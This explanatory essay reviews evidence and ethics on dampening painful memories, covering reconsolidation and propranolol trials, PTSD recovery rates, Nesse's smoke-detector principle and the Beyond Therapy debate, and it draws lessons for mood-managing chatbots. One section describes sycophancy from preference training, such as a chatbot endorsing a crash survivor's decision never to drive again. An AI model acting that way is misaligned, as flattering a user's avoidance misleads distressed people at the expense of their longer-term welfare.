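# Does dampening painful memories and emotions help people? The evidence and its lessons for AI that manages mood

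## What it means to dampen a painful memory or feeling

Dampening means deliberately making a painful feeling weaker, or making a painful memory less upsetting or less likely to come to mind. People do it with drugs, therapy and ordinary habits like turning on the television, and psychologists have long disagreed about whether it helps. The question now applies to AI chatbots too, because people turn to them when distressed, and their replies can strengthen or weaken a feeling.

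Suppose a woman writes to a chatbot the day after a car crash. She isn't badly hurt, but she keeps reliving the headlights and the noise. The chatbot could ask her for details, change the subject, or suggest another way to see the crash, such as that she braked in time and everyone lived. It could also listen, by acknowledging what she wrote and letting her decide where to take the conversation.

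Whether any of these replies "helps" depends on which of four things it is supposed to change. The first is her memory of the facts, such as which lane she was in, which she will want to keep for the insurer. The second is the memory's emotional force, meaning how hard her heart pounds when she thinks of it. The third is how often the memory intrudes. An intrusive memory is a vivid memory of a bad event that comes to mind without any attempt to recall it, although *Intrusive Memories of Trauma in the Laboratory* notes that sights and sounds resembling the original event often set it off. The fourth is her mood this evening, which may have little to do with the other three.

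Mood and intrusive memories can change separately. Zetsche, Ehring and Ehlers (2009), in *The effects of rumination on mood and intrusive memories*, showed 101 healthy volunteers 17.5 minutes of real footage from the aftermath of road accidents, then randomly assigned them to twelve minutes of guided thinking. One group dwelt on "why" and "what if" questions about the video. Another answered quiz questions, such as naming as many African countries as they could. The third went back over the video and connected it to what they had done before the session and what they planned to do afterwards. The group that dwelt on the questions recovered less from its sadness than the others did, but the researchers found no significant difference between the groups in the number of intrusive memories. Watching a film is much milder than being in a crash, so we can infer little from this study about how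 large either effect would be in the woman's case. But it does show why a mood rating at the end of a chat is a poor guide to whether the memory of the headlights will return that night.

### Avoidance, suppression, distraction, reappraisal, acceptance, rumination

Avoidance means staying away from reminders, thoughts or situations linked to distress. The woman, for example, takes the long way to work to avoid passing the junction. Suppression means deliberately keeping a thought or memory out of mind, and it tends to start when avoidance fails. In *Everything you ever wanted to know about the Think/No-Think task*, Nardo and Anderson (2024) describe people who first avoid a reminder and then, if they meet one anyway, try to stop the memory it brings back. When the woman has to drive past the junction, she feels the memory of the scene coming and pushes it away.

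To distract herself, she rings a friend and talks about football, which gives her mind something else to do. This sounds close to suppression, and researchers have often conflated the two. In a 1980s experiment, psychologists told volunteers to try not to think of a white bear. Mamat, Levy and Bayley (2024) point out in *Reconsidering thought suppression and ironic processing* that a volunteer could follow that instruction by blanking out all thought, picturing a pink elephant or repeating a tune, and that these differ in effort and probably in effect. The word "suppression" also causes confusion because "expressive suppression", as *Positive and Negative Emotion Regulation in Adolescence* explains, means hiding the outward signs of an emotion. The woman may do this by keeping a straight face at dinner while thinking only about the crash.

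With reappraisal, she keeps thinking about the crash but changes how she interprets it so that it feels different. She might tell herself "I braked in time" instead of "I nearly killed someone". With acceptance, she doesn't try to change the interpretation or the feeling, and might tell herself "I'm shaking, and I can let that be." Acceptance isn't strictly dampening, because the aim is to stop trying to change the feeling, though the feeling may well fade as a result.

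Rumination is repetitive, passive dwelling on distress and its causes. Zetsche and her co-workers had eight therapists pick out sentences typical of patients, and one was "Why do people have to drive that recklessly?" Some theorists suspect that rumination is a form of avoidance, because abstract questions like this one keep a person from picturing the worst moment of the crash. If so, someone could talk about the crash for a whole conversation and still avoid that memory. Psychologists call it co-rumination when two parties repeatedly rehash a problem and the bad feelings around it without moving towards a solution. A chatbot could easily be one of those parties, because it doesn't get tired.

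This matters for the reply that asks for details, because "getting her to talk" can mean several different things. Debriefing is a structured session soon after a trauma in which a leader takes people through the event and their feelings about it. Some trials found that it left people worse off. Trauma-focused therapy is a planned course of treatment in which a person who already has post-traumatic stress disorder works through the memory. A chatbot that asks a few unplanned questions on day one is providing neither debriefing nor therapy.

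Textbooks used to sort these strategies into good ones, such as reappraisal and acceptance, and bad ones, such as suppression and rumination. *Emotion regulation variability and flexibility in daily life* (de la Fuente, Karbach and colleagues, 2026) repeats earlier researchers' warning against the "fallacy of uniform efficacy", the assumption that a strategy has the same effect in every situation. Calling a friend to talk about football, for example, may help someone through the first evening but serve them badly over the following year.

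### How an emotional memory forms and changes

During the crash, the woman's body releases adrenaline and cortisol. *Enhancing Psychological Interventions for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder (PTSD) Treatment* (Marchetta, Mancini and colleagues, 2023) describes how these hormones strengthen the memory of what is happening, partly through the amygdala, a brain region central to fear. This is one reason she will remember the headlights and not what was on the radio.

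During the next stage, consolidation, the nerve cells that were active in the crash switch on genes and build proteins that remodel the connections between them. This takes minutes to hours and turns a fragile trace into a stable memory. A slower reorganisation then runs for weeks to years. The memory depends at first on the hippocampus, deep in the brain, and gradually comes to depend on the neocortex, the brain's outer layers. A treatment meant to interrupt the fast phase therefore has to be given within hours, and most of that phase is over by the time the woman opens the chatbot the next day.

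Researchers long assumed that consolidation happened only once. Reconsolidation is the proposal that recalling a memory can make it temporarily unstable, so that the brain has to store it again, possibly in a changed form. The idea gained wide attention in 2000, when Karim Nader and colleagues disrupted a fear memory in rats by giving them a drug that blocks protein production just after they recalled it. This line of research is persuasive because the blocking drugs had no effect when researchers gave them long after recall, or when the animals had not recalled the memory. *A critical perspective on updating drug memories* puts the unstable period at no more than about six hours.

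Recall does not always open this window, and opening it is not always helpful. According to Merlo, Belluscio and colleagues (2024), in *Memory persistence*, it opens only when there is a moderate mismatch between what the animal expects and what happens. Astill Wright, Horstmann and colleagues (2021), in *Consolidation/reconsolidation therapies for the prevention and treatment of PTSD and re-experiencing*, list three possible outcomes, in which the memory becomes weaker, stays unchanged or becomes stronger. If a chatbot gets the woman to relive the crash while she is terrified, her memory of it will not necessarily weaken.

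If the mismatch is large or lasts long enough, extinction takes over instead. Extinction is new learning that competes with the old fear and leaves the original memory in place. If the woman drives through the junction twenty times and nothing happens, she learns that it is safe, and her fear drops. But in rats, extinguished fears return over time, in a new setting or after another shock. The woman's fear might likewise return six months later, at a similar junction in another town, or after a near miss.

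It is uncertain how much of this carries over to people. Merlo and co-authors report that some recent attempts to weaken human fear memories with propranolol, a blood-pressure drug, during the supposed window did not reproduce the earlier successes. Astill Wright and co-authors acknowledge that nobody can directly measure whether reconsolidation has taken place in a person. The term "reconsolidation therapy" therefore describes what clinicians hope a treatment does.

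### PTSD, and getting better without treatment

Post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) is a lasting condition, defined more strictly than the term's everyday use suggests. *Personal Narratives in Trauma-Related Disorders* sets out the current American criteria. The person must have been exposed to actual or threatened death, serious injury or sexual assault, whether directly, as a witness, through someone close or through work such as the emergency services. They must also have four kinds of symptoms: re-experiencing (nightmares, flashbacks), avoidance, negative thoughts and feelings, and heightened arousal such as irritability or constant watchfulness. The symptoms must last at least a month and cause serious distress or interfere with ordinary life, so nobody has PTSD the day after a crash. The woman has early symptoms, which are very common and may or may not develop into PTSD.

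Post-traumatic stress often fades with time. *Change in prevalence of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Diamond, Airdrie and colleagues, 2022) pooled 78 studies covering 16,484 adults who had been through a trauma, leaving out treatment trials and samples in which most people had received treatment. It found that 27.0% had PTSD one month after the event, 17.6% at three months and 16.9% at a year. For road crashes, *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the prevalence of post-traumatic stress disorder* (Shahsavarinia, Sabahi and colleagues, 2025) found that 29.4% had PTSD at one month and 18.8% at three months.

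Comparing percentages from different studies is risky, because the studies that measured people at three months may simply have recruited less distressed people. Diamond's team dealt with this by also looking at change within the same studies. Between one and three months the share with PTSD fell by 9 percentage points; between three and six months it barely moved. That leaves a sizeable minority whose PTSD persists, and for them waiting is not much of a plan. (Recovery here only means no longer meeting the criteria. Post-traumatic growth, positive psychological change that people attribute to their struggle with a trauma, is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.)

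A company might offer its chatbot to 1,000 trauma survivors one month after the event, count 270 cases of PTSD at the start and 176 two months later, and announce that cases have fallen by more than a third. Based on Diamond's figures, we would expect the same fall without the chatbot. To test whether the chatbot helped, the company would need to randomly assign people to use it or go without it. Otherwise the users might differ from the non-users to begin with, because people tend to look for help when they feel at their worst and have the most room to improve.

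### Reading a standardised mean difference and a risk ratio

Trials measure symptoms on all sorts of questionnaires, so reviewers convert the results to a common scale. The standardised mean difference is the gap between two groups' average scores, divided by the spread of the scores. Say a treated group averages 30 points on a PTSD questionnaire, the comparison group averages 40, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 20. Then:

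(30 − 40) / 20 = −0.5

A negative value means the treated group had fewer symptoms, and zero means no difference. By a widely used rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 in either direction is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, a value of −0.5 means the average treated person has fewer symptoms than about 69% of the comparison group. That is a worthwhile benefit, but the two groups still overlap a great deal.

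The risk ratio is for outcomes that either happen or don't. If 10 of 100 treated people develop PTSD and 15 of 100 untreated people do, the ratio is 0.10 / 0.15, or about 0.67, which means a third fewer cases. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratio doesn't show how common the problem was. In this example, treatment prevents five cases per 100 people, but if only 3 in 100 would have developed PTSD anyway, the same ratio would mean one case prevented per 100.

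Astill Wright and co-authors found that treatments aimed at consolidation, given soon after a trauma to prevent PTSD, had a risk ratio of 0.67 across 2,821 people, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.50 to 0.90. The interval is, roughly, the range of true values that fit the data, and this one stays below 1. For treatments of existing PTSD that aim at reconsolidation, the pooled standardised mean difference was −1.42, which looks very large but averages very different treatments. Four trials comparing one talking therapy with a waiting list gave −3.64, while seven comparisons involving drugs or electroconvulsive therapy gave −0.26, with an interval that included zero. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence for all three figures as very low. How far a pooled figure can be trusted depends on the quality of the trials and on what the comparison group received.

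### How an AI system comes to manage mood

A mood-optimizing AI is a system whose training or design rewards it, openly or in effect, for making users feel better in the short term. This can happen without anyone intending it. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes how it usually happens. Raters choose which replies they prefer, and training makes similar replies more likely, which favours whatever feels good in the next turn. One result is sycophancy, in which an AI system agrees with or endorses what the user says without justification. If the woman writes that she should never drive again, a sycophantic chatbot endorses her avoidance by telling her that this sounds wise.

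Developers can also deliberately set a goal for the user's well-being. Anderson's group wants developers to offer at least one optional mode that is trained and evaluated on how people fare days or weeks after a conversation. A developer could just as easily choose the cruder goal of improving the user's mood by the end of the chat, and the two goals might favour different replies to the same message about the crash.

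Other features choose which memories to bring up. A chatbot that keeps notes on past conversations has to pick which of them to mention, and a photo app that makes albums of the past year has to pick the pictures. If the software leaves out whatever upset the user last time, reminders of the crash will stop appearing without notice, and the woman will no longer have to avoid them herself. Software that follows up on whatever seemed most important may instead ask her about the crash on a good day.

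## Theory: what painful feelings may be for, and the ethical dispute over blunting memory

Much of the case against dampening rests on the idea that painful feelings are useful, so a person who dampens one loses something even if she feels better. Researchers have proposed uses for most of the feelings the woman in the car crash might have. Fear keeps her attention on the junction and makes her slow down there. Regret involves comparing what she did with what she might have done, which could teach her to leave a longer gap next time. If the crash was partly her fault, guilt may lead her to ring the other driver and apologise. If it was his, anger may lead her to insist that he pays for the car. Sadness is harder to explain, but a common suggestion is that it makes people withdraw from something that has failed and prompts others to help.

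Stories like these are easy to make up, and a feeling can fit one without having evolved for that purpose. Physical pain offers firmer evidence because some people are born unable to feel it. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl with mutations in SCN9A, a gene that pain-sensing nerves need to send signals. At six months she bit her fingers while teething and showed no distress. At four she broke a bone in her foot, but because she didn't seem to be in pain, doctors mistook the redness for a skin infection, and nobody X-rayed the foot for weeks. By the time she was five, adults had taught her not to bite her fingers, partly by reasoning with her. Instruction can evidently provide some of the protection that pain does, but only against dangers that somebody has thought of.

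Damage to the amygdala is a closer parallel to blunted memory. *Beyond Therapy* (2003), a report by the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the US president, describes patients with such damage who remember everyday events normally but recall frightening ones without the fear. They then have trouble learning to avoid danger.

But these patients, like the girl, have lost a whole capacity. Their cases are good evidence that pain and fear are worth having, though they are weak evidence about what happens when someone dampens a single memory.

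### Nesse's smoke-detector principle

The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse uses the example of a smoke detector to explain why so many painful feelings seem unnecessary even though the capacity for them is useful. A detector that never went off over burnt toast might also miss a fire. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) applies the same reasoning to anxiety, pain, vomiting, coughing and other bodily defences.

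Suppose a response gives complete protection. It is then worth making whenever the expected harm is greater than the cost of responding:

chance of danger × harm > cost of response

Nesse's example is a noise that might be a lion. Running away costs 100 calories and an attack costs 10,000, a ratio of 1 to 100, so it pays to run whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. (If running prevented only half the harm, the threshold would be 2%.)

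Nesse's conclusion that 99% of responses will be false alarms is true only of noises right at the threshold. The animal also runs from a louder noise with a 30% chance of being a lion, and only 70% of those alarms are false. The overall share of false alarms depends on the mix of noises, but it can still be very high. An animal might hear 1,000 noises, each with a 2% chance of being a lion. If a run does 1 unit of harm and an attack does 100, running every time does 1,000 units of harm, while never running leads to 20 attacks and 2,000 units of harm. The animal that always runs does better, although 980 of its 1,000 runs are unnecessary.

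Both sides of the dispute over dampening can use these numbers. A drug that stopped the animal from running on one occasion would have had a 98% chance of doing no harm, but if it had stopped the animal from running at all, lions would have attacked it 20 times. Nesse thinks this helps explain why doctors can often relieve anxiety, fever or a cough safely but occasionally cause a disaster, as when too much cough suppression after surgery leads to pneumonia.

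However, suppressing an alarm can leave the animal worse off on average, even though it will nearly always be safe. Preventing one run at random saves 1 for certain but adds a 2% chance of losing 100, an expected loss of 2. Blunting an alarm becomes a good bet when someone has better information than the alarm was based on. If you can see that there is nothing behind the bush, a lion is very unlikely and running is a waste. Turning a response down partway can also be a good bet, because many defences come in degrees and are often stronger than the situation requires.

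The argument also assumes that a false alarm does little harm, which is plausible if the woman's heart races for a minute at the junction. But if fear keeps her off the road for a year and she loses her job, the harm might be 40 on the same scale, and the response would make sense only if the chance of disaster were at least 40%. The smoke-detector principle therefore gives a reason to expect much needless fear in healthy people, but very little reason to put up with PTSD.

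Nesse and his colleagues have suggested that the principle might also apply to depression. *The "Clinician's illusion" and the epidemiology, diagnosis and treatment of depressive disorders* explains that their case for panic depends partly on speed, since an impala that stops to investigate a noise may discover a predator too late to escape. Depression lasts for weeks or months, which leaves plenty of time to check whether a threat is real, so if it has a function, it is probably a different one from panic's.

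### The analytical rumination hypothesis

In 2009 Paul Andrews and J. Anderson Thomson proposed that the function of depression is to make people think. According to their analytical rumination hypothesis, dwelling on a problem is the useful part of being depressed, which is an argument against interrupting it. Critics can question each of the hypothesis's four main premises.

The analytical rumination hypothesis holds that depression is typically a response to a hard problem, most often a social one. *Testing the Analytical Rumination Hypothesis* describes dilemmas in which a person has several goals and cannot see how to meet them all. For instance, a woman who discovers that her husband is having an affair may want both to keep her family together and to leave him. Some depressions follow an illness or a birth, or have no identifiable trigger. These cases limit the hypothesis but do not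 refute it, since *Measuring the Bright Side of Being Blue* attributes only "many depressions" to this mechanism.

The next claim is that such problems need long, uninterrupted analysis, and that the symptoms of depression free up time and attention for it. The wife loses interest in her work and friends and can't stop thinking about the affair. She works out what caused it, which parts of the problem she needs to solve, what she could do, and the drawbacks of each option.

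Clinicians tend to disagree most on this point. They use "rumination" to mean passive thinking, such as asking "why does this always happen to me?" for hours without arriving at anything to do about it. Poor concentration and indecision are also standard symptoms of depression, which is odd if the condition exists to help people make hard decisions. However, *Measuring the Bright Side of Being Blue* cites evidence that depressed mood goes with greater accuracy on complex tasks. But a low mood is much milder than a depressive illness, and what helps in one may not help in the other. Part of the disagreement may be only about what "rumination" means. The paper introduces a questionnaire specifically for analytical rumination, which may help people even if passive rumination harms them.

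For the hypothesis to hold, the analysis must then lead the person to a way of dealing with the problem, and the depression must lift as a result. In support, *Cognitive Behavior Therapy for Depression From an Evolutionary Perspective* points out that most episodes of depression end without treatment, whereas a fear of heights tends to last for life unless the person does something about it. We would expect this difference if rumination solved problems, but also if circumstances changed, friends stepped in, or the episodes simply ran their course. Researchers can't separate these explanations using recovery rates alone, so they have to test whether people who analyse more recover sooner.

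Finally, the benefits must have outweighed the harms for long enough that natural selection preserved the tendency. According to *Is Depression “Evolutionary” or Just “Adaptive”?*, the tendency has to vary between people, pass from parents to children, and give the children who inherit it an advantage in survival or reproduction. Showing that rumination is sometimes useful today doesn't establish any of that. The advantage would also have to be large, because depression disrupts sleep, appetite and sex and raises the risk of suicide. The same paper describes another proposed function of depression, which is to get help from partners and friends. If that is the main function, the wife may need company more than time alone to think.

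Even if all four premises were true, they would only count against some kinds of dampening. Thinking might help the wife decide whether to leave her husband, so a friend or chatbot that distracts her from the question every evening could be doing her a disservice. The memory of headlights coming towards a windscreen leaves no such question to answer, so the premises wouldn't count against dampening it. Natural selection also favours whatever leaves more descendants, whether or not it is good for the person who has the feeling.

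### *Beyond Therapy* and its critics

The ethical dispute began with propranolol. In a small trial published in 2002, researchers gave the drug to emergency-room patients within six hours of a trauma, and the results made it seem possible that a pill could make a memory less painful. The President's Council on Bioethics asked what would follow if some drug could do this, which is a separate question from whether propranolol does. The Council was uneasy about the idea, though it accepted that some memories are painful enough to ruin a life and made no policy recommendations. The law professor Adam Kolber replied in detail in *Therapeutic Forgetting* (2006). He assumed a drug that was safe and effective, because doctors would have ordinary medical reasons to reject any other kind.

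**Truthful memory.** The Council imagined a man who sees a murder and immediately takes a drug so that the memory won't haunt him. When asked about it later, he might say, "Yes, I was there. But it wasn't so terrible." He remembers the facts correctly but has lost his sense of how bad the murder was, because we judge past events partly by how we feel when we remember them.

Kolber answers that memory is no standard of truth even without drugs. People forget selectively, reinterpret the past and rate themselves as better drivers than they are. A traumatised person who panics at a harmless noise is also out of touch with reality, and a drug that stopped the panic would bring her closer to it. He adds that a man who feels nothing about a murder he witnessed has probably had too high a dose. This seems right for trauma patients, but it doesn't quite settle the case of the murder witness, because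 memory's existing flaws are no reason to make it worse. The case for dampening a feeling depends on whether it was out of proportion to begin with.

**Coming to terms with it.** A drug of this kind has to be taken within hours of the event, before anyone can tell who will develop PTSD and who will recover unaided. The Council worried that people who would have coped well without it, and perhaps found some meaning in what happened, would lose the chance to do so. *Disembodied neurorights?* quotes a more recent version of this concern, that blunting a memory deprives someone of a "redemption sequence", a part of their life story in which something bad leads to something good.

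Some experiences offer little to redeem. After a plane crash in San Diego in 1978, desk clerks and baggage handlers had to retrieve the bodies, and many were too distraught to return to work. Kolber sees no reason why they should have had to find something worthwhile in the experience. He also points out that a drug could help people come to terms with an event faster, and that someone who takes ten years to do so when he could have taken two is not obviously admirable. Both sides are partly predicting how people recover, and follow-up studies can test those predictions better than philosophical argument can.

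Kolber suspects that much of the Council's unease is a preference for the way people already respond. To test this, he imagines a planet, Dearth, whose inhabitants are like us but suffer less from traumatic memories. A new drug would make their memories as vivid and persistent as ours. Hardly anyone would say that a Dearthling ought to take it. If so, it is hard to see why a human should have to refuse a drug that would make her more like a Dearthling. Some humans are already about as resilient as Dearthlings, and nobody thinks they are missing out on being human.

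The thought experiment is a good reply to the claim that ordinary human suffering is valuable because it is ordinary, but a weaker one to someone who thinks a particular feeling is deserved. If Dearthlings also felt no guilt about killing people, we might well want them to take the drug.

**Moral response.** The Council's example of a deserved feeling is the guilt that torments Shakespeare's Lady Macbeth over a murder she helped bring about. Without that guilt, she would feel better but would still be a murderer. The Council had similar fears about criminals taking a drug between crimes and soldiers taking one between battles, and it asked whether a society that could dull bad memories would stop caring about cruelty.

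Kolber accepts that someone should study whether a given drug weakens people's inhibitions. But he notes that doctors treat soldiers' physical wounds even though this makes war less horrible, and that people already drink to dull painful memories without most of us wanting to ban alcohol. Besides, a large part of what makes an atrocity bad is what it does to the survivors, so relieving their distress makes the outcome less bad rather than just making it seem so. These are good replies on behalf of victims, but they do little to justify blunting the memories of wrongdoers such as Lady Macbeth.

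**Duties to remember.** The Council's hardest case is the Holocaust. Dulling a survivor's memories might be a kindness to that person, but if every survivor dulled their memories, everyone else would lose something indispensable. The Council thought that the community has an obligation to remember and that this falls unfairly on the people who were there, but it didn't think anyone should force survivors to go on suffering for the sake of others.

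Kolber thinks that duties to remember are common but that few of them justify a law. Keeping a memory as a tribute to the dead means more when a person could have let it go, though he admits that someone who dampens the memory at twenty can't choose to embrace it at fifty. The duty is stronger when a memory can protect other people. He says that a bystander who is the only person to have seen a serial rapist's face ought to keep the memory if it will help to convict the rapist. If the only witness is the victim, we might expect her to wait an hour for a police artist before taking the drug, but it is much less clear that she should wait more than six hours if the drug would no longer work by then. Kolber suggests narrow rules for these cases, such as extending the laws on obstruction of justice, and otherwise defends a "freedom of memory".

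Liao and Sandberg (2008), in *The normativity of memory modification*, reach a similar position. They would let individuals choose as long as using the technology doesn't harm them or others in certain ways and they have no prima facie duty to keep the memory (a duty that holds unless something more important overrides it). This is a sensible default, but most of the disagreement is about the exceptions. The Council could accept the rule and still argue that living with a falsified past harms the person who does so.

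### Erler on authenticity

The Council also suggested that altering memories could undermine a person's identity. Erler (2010), in *Does Memory Modification Threaten Our Authenticity?*, finds the Council's version of this worry inadequate, because people change a great deal over a lifetime without becoming someone else, and some of those changes are for the better. He thinks the real issue is authenticity, or being true to oneself, and compares three accounts of it.

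On one account, you are authentic if you act on desires that you wholeheartedly endorse. Existentialist accounts also require honesty, so Lady Macbeth would be inauthentic if she erased her memory of the murder, because she would be deceiving herself about what she did. Erler adds his own account, in which authenticity means staying faithful to central features of who you actually are, when doing so is valuable.

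The case of Elisabeth shows how these accounts differ. Her classmates bullied and excluded her at school. She is now happy and successful, but she still resents them, though not obsessively, and keeps her distance because none of them has apologised. Then she takes a drug that blunts the memories, gets back in touch and enjoys it. Neither of the other accounts gives a reason to object, because she endorsed the choice and has no false beliefs about what happened. Erler thinks she has still given something up, because her disposition to withhold forgiveness until someone apologised was a reasonable response to how they treated her, and she got rid of it to feel better.

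The point is subtle, and perhaps not very strong in Elisabeth's case. Her friend Sonya went through much the same thing and bears no grudge, which Erler also considers reasonable. If both reactions are reasonable, it isn't obvious why Elisabeth should have to keep the more painful one. Erler does allow that her well-being might outweigh the loss. The argument is more convincing when only one reaction is appropriate, as with Lady Macbeth's guilt, and there it fills the gap that Kolber leaves.

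Erler's objection also applies to methods other than drugs. He says he would object in the same way if Elisabeth had dulled her memories by repeating positive mantras every day, provided the mantras worked directly on the feeling without changing her mind about anything. By that test, reminding the woman in the crash that she braked in time differs from soothing her until she stops thinking about the crash, because the reminder gives her a reason to feel better.

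Later philosophers have tended to say that the answer depends on the details. In *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, Leuenberger (2022) argues that it matters which aspect of a memory changes, what kind of experience it concerns and how the process works. In *The Ethics of Memory Modification*, Zawadzki (2023) argues that people build their identities together with others, so someone who alters a memory without considering those relationships may find it harder to maintain her own identity. For example, if the woman's sister was also in the car, the crash is part of both sisters' lives.

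### Would people take the drug?

Newman, Berkowitz and colleagues (2011), in *Attitudes about memory dampening drugs depend on context and country*, asked Americans and New Zealanders to imagine being the victim of an assault, either as a soldier on a peacekeeping mission or as a restaurant manager walking home from work. Participants were generally against using a drug to dampen the memory. Americans who imagined being the soldier were more in favour of access to the drug than those who imagined being the manager.

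Aeon's *My spotless mind* reports that Elizabeth Loftus, a psychologist who also worked on that study, put a similar question to nearly 1,000 people. More than 80% said they would refuse the drug, and 46% thought people shouldn't be allowed the choice. These may well be the same participants, so the figures shouldn't be counted as a second survey that supports the first.

People's views on using such a drug seem to depend on the memory. In YouGov's *Remember remember*, which quotes respondents from Tunisia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates, over a quarter said nobody should ever use one, while more than half would permit it only in extreme cases such as rape or war. Demand for deleting minor memories is low. Dectech's *The Worth* found that only 26% of respondents would pay more than £20 to delete an embarrassing one.

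Imagining an assault is different from living with the memory of one, so these figures don't show what trauma survivors would choose. Kolber quotes a few who had strong views. One, after nearly 14 years of trauma, said she would take the drug because she could hardly go on. Another had watched both her teenage sons die after a speeding patrol car hit their car. She objected that she had needed every detail for the manslaughter trial and would not risk losing any good memories of the boys. A drug that dulled only the pain would meet both objections. But she also wrote that reliving the night, though painful, helped her feel she was doing something positive with it.

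## Laboratory experiments on weakening or blocking memories

Researchers can create mild fears in a laboratory and test whether a drug dulls the pain of a memory while leaving the facts intact. Much of this work builds on rat experiments that Karim Nader and his colleagues published in 2000. They trained each rat to freeze at a tone by pairing the tone with a shock. The next day they played the tone again without a shock, then injected anisomycin, a drug that blocks protein production, into the rat's amygdala. In later tests, these rats behaved as if they had lost the fear memory.

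The result was the same when the researchers waited 14 days before replaying the tone, by which time the memory should have been stable. The drug had no effect on rats that hadn't heard the tone again, so it hadn't simply damaged the amygdala. It also had no effect when the researchers injected it six hours after the tone.

Rats can't report what they remember, so it's unclear whether a rat that no longer freezes has forgotten that the tone comes before a shock or still expects the shock but fears it less. Anisomycin is also too toxic to give to people.

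### Kindt's experiment with spider pictures

In *Beyond extinction*, Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009) dealt with both problems. They gave people propranolol, which affects protein production only indirectly, and asked them what they expected to happen. On the first day, 60 volunteers looked at two pictures of spiders, only one of which came with electric shocks.

The researchers measured fear by playing bursts of loud noise through headphones and recording how hard the volunteers blinked. Everyone blinks at a sudden noise, but people blink harder if they are already afraid, so the useful measure is the difference in blink strength between the shock picture and the safe one. The volunteers also rated how strongly they expected a shock each time a picture appeared.

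On the second day, 20 people took propranolol and then saw the shock picture once, without a shock. Another 20 did the same with a placebo. The remaining 20 took propranolol but didn't see the picture.

On the third day, everyone saw both pictures repeatedly without shocks. The placebo group still blinked harder at the shock picture, and so did the people who had taken propranolol the day before without seeing that picture. The group that had combined the drug with the reminder blinked equally hard at both. The researchers then gave some unexpected shocks, which normally bring an extinguished fear back. The fear returned in the placebo group but not in the combined group. Yet the combined group's shock ratings were like everyone else's, which showed that they still knew which spider picture had been paired with shocks even though it no longer startled them more than the other.

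This looks like a very small version of the drug that the President's Council on Bioethics worried about, which would remove the feeling from a memory but leave the facts. I call it very small because the memory was a day old and concerned a shock that the volunteers knew was coming. Blinking is also a reflex, so a weaker blink doesn't necessarily mean that someone feels calmer.

The "erasing" in the paper's subtitle is also stronger than the evidence. Kindt and colleagues acknowledge that the fear memory may have been intact but inaccessible, and that no behavioural test can distinguish the two. Some later rat experiments make this a serious possibility. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* (Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues, 2019) describes rats that had learned to stay in a white compartment because leaving it brought a shock. After a reminder and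 a dose of cycloheximide, another drug that blocks protein production, they no longer stayed there. When they received a second dose just before the test, they stayed again. Lithium chloride, which makes rats ill but doesn't block protein production, had the same two effects. One explanation is that the rats could retrieve the memory only in the state the drug had put them in. If this happened in people, a fear that seemed erased might come back.

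Even so, the human results looked strong for some years. Kindt's laboratory repeated the finding several times. *Propranolol-induced inhibition of unconditioned stimulus-reactivated fear memory prevents the return of fear* reports three experiments, with 127 volunteers, that used the shock itself as the reminder. Propranolol then reduced fear of every picture associated with the shock for at least two weeks. *Verbal manipulations of learning expectancy do not enhance reconsolidation* (Marinos, Simioni and Ashbaugh, 2022) describes an experiment on people who already had a strong fear of spiders. Those who took propranolol after a reminder were more willing to approach a spider a year later than those who took a placebo.

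### The failed replications

Later experiments, including some from Kindt's own laboratory, did not reliably reproduce the effect. Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, gave 44 students propranolol 90 minutes before showing them the shock picture. Their blood pressure fell, so the drug was active, but the next day the picture startled them as much as before. It still startled them after a dozen or more showings without a shock, which is odd because such showings usually reduce fear on their own. In *In Search for Boundary Conditions of Reconsolidation*, researchers from the same laboratory reported that propranolol had no effect, whether people saw the reminder in the original setting or a new one.

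In Belgium, Chalkia and colleagues registered their plan in advance and compared four groups of 15 people. Taking propranolol after the reminder had no lasting effect. One group took a second dose an hour before the final test, and they startled less at everything while the drug was in their blood. But when the researchers gave a few new shocks, the startle response increased in this group as it did in the others. Propranolol calmed them temporarily but had no detectable effect on the memory. That might be enough for some purposes, but reconsolidation theory predicts that the drug would weaken the memory itself.

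A placebo group can also show that an apparent success was not due to the drug. *Modification of Fear Memory by Pharmacological and Behavioural Interventions during Reconsolidation* reports an experiment in which people saw two pictures paired with shocks, then saw only one of them again before the test. Those who took propranolol were later less afraid of the picture they had seen again than of the other, but the placebo group showed the same pattern.

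The animal results have become less certain too. Luyten, Schnell and colleagues (2021), in *Lack of drug-induced post-retrieval amnesia for auditory fear memories in rats*, ran seven preregistered experiments with four drugs and saw no loss of fear in any. The combined data were about ten times more likely if the drugs had no effect than if they had one. One experiment copied the training and reminder that Nader's team had used, but the researchers injected the drug under the skin and not into the amygdala. Its result therefore doesn't refute the original finding, but it counts against the hope that a drug that reaches the whole body, as a pill would, can have the same effect.

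Some of these failures are hard to interpret. Chalkia's volunteers barely startled at the reminder, and several teams found that people had learned the fear only weakly, which leaves a drug little to remove. Weak fear can't explain every failure, though, since Bos's students did show fear and it persisted. Luyten and colleagues also know of unpublished failures in other laboratories, so the published successes probably make the effect look more reliable than it is.

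### Does the reminder have to contain a surprise?

Defenders of reconsolidation explain the failures by arguing that a memory becomes unstable only after a moderate mismatch, meaning that the reminder must contain some surprise but not too much.

Sevenster and colleagues, also in Kindt's laboratory, had tested this by giving people a shock on every second showing of a picture. The next day, different groups saw the picture one, two or four times without a shock. People expected the first picture to come without a shock, but not the second. Four in a row contained several surprises, which might lead people to start learning a new rule and leave the old memory unchanged. Everyone took propranolol, but only the people who had seen exactly two pictures lost their fear. A general calming effect of the drug doesn't easily explain that pattern.

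Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, repeated the experiment in the same laboratory with 91 people and a preregistered plan. They found no sign that the drug had worked in the two-picture group, but the comparison groups didn't behave as expected either. On the third day, all three groups startled about as much at the safe picture as at the shock picture, so there was no clear fear for the drug to have removed. After some new shocks, fear of the shock picture returned in all three groups.

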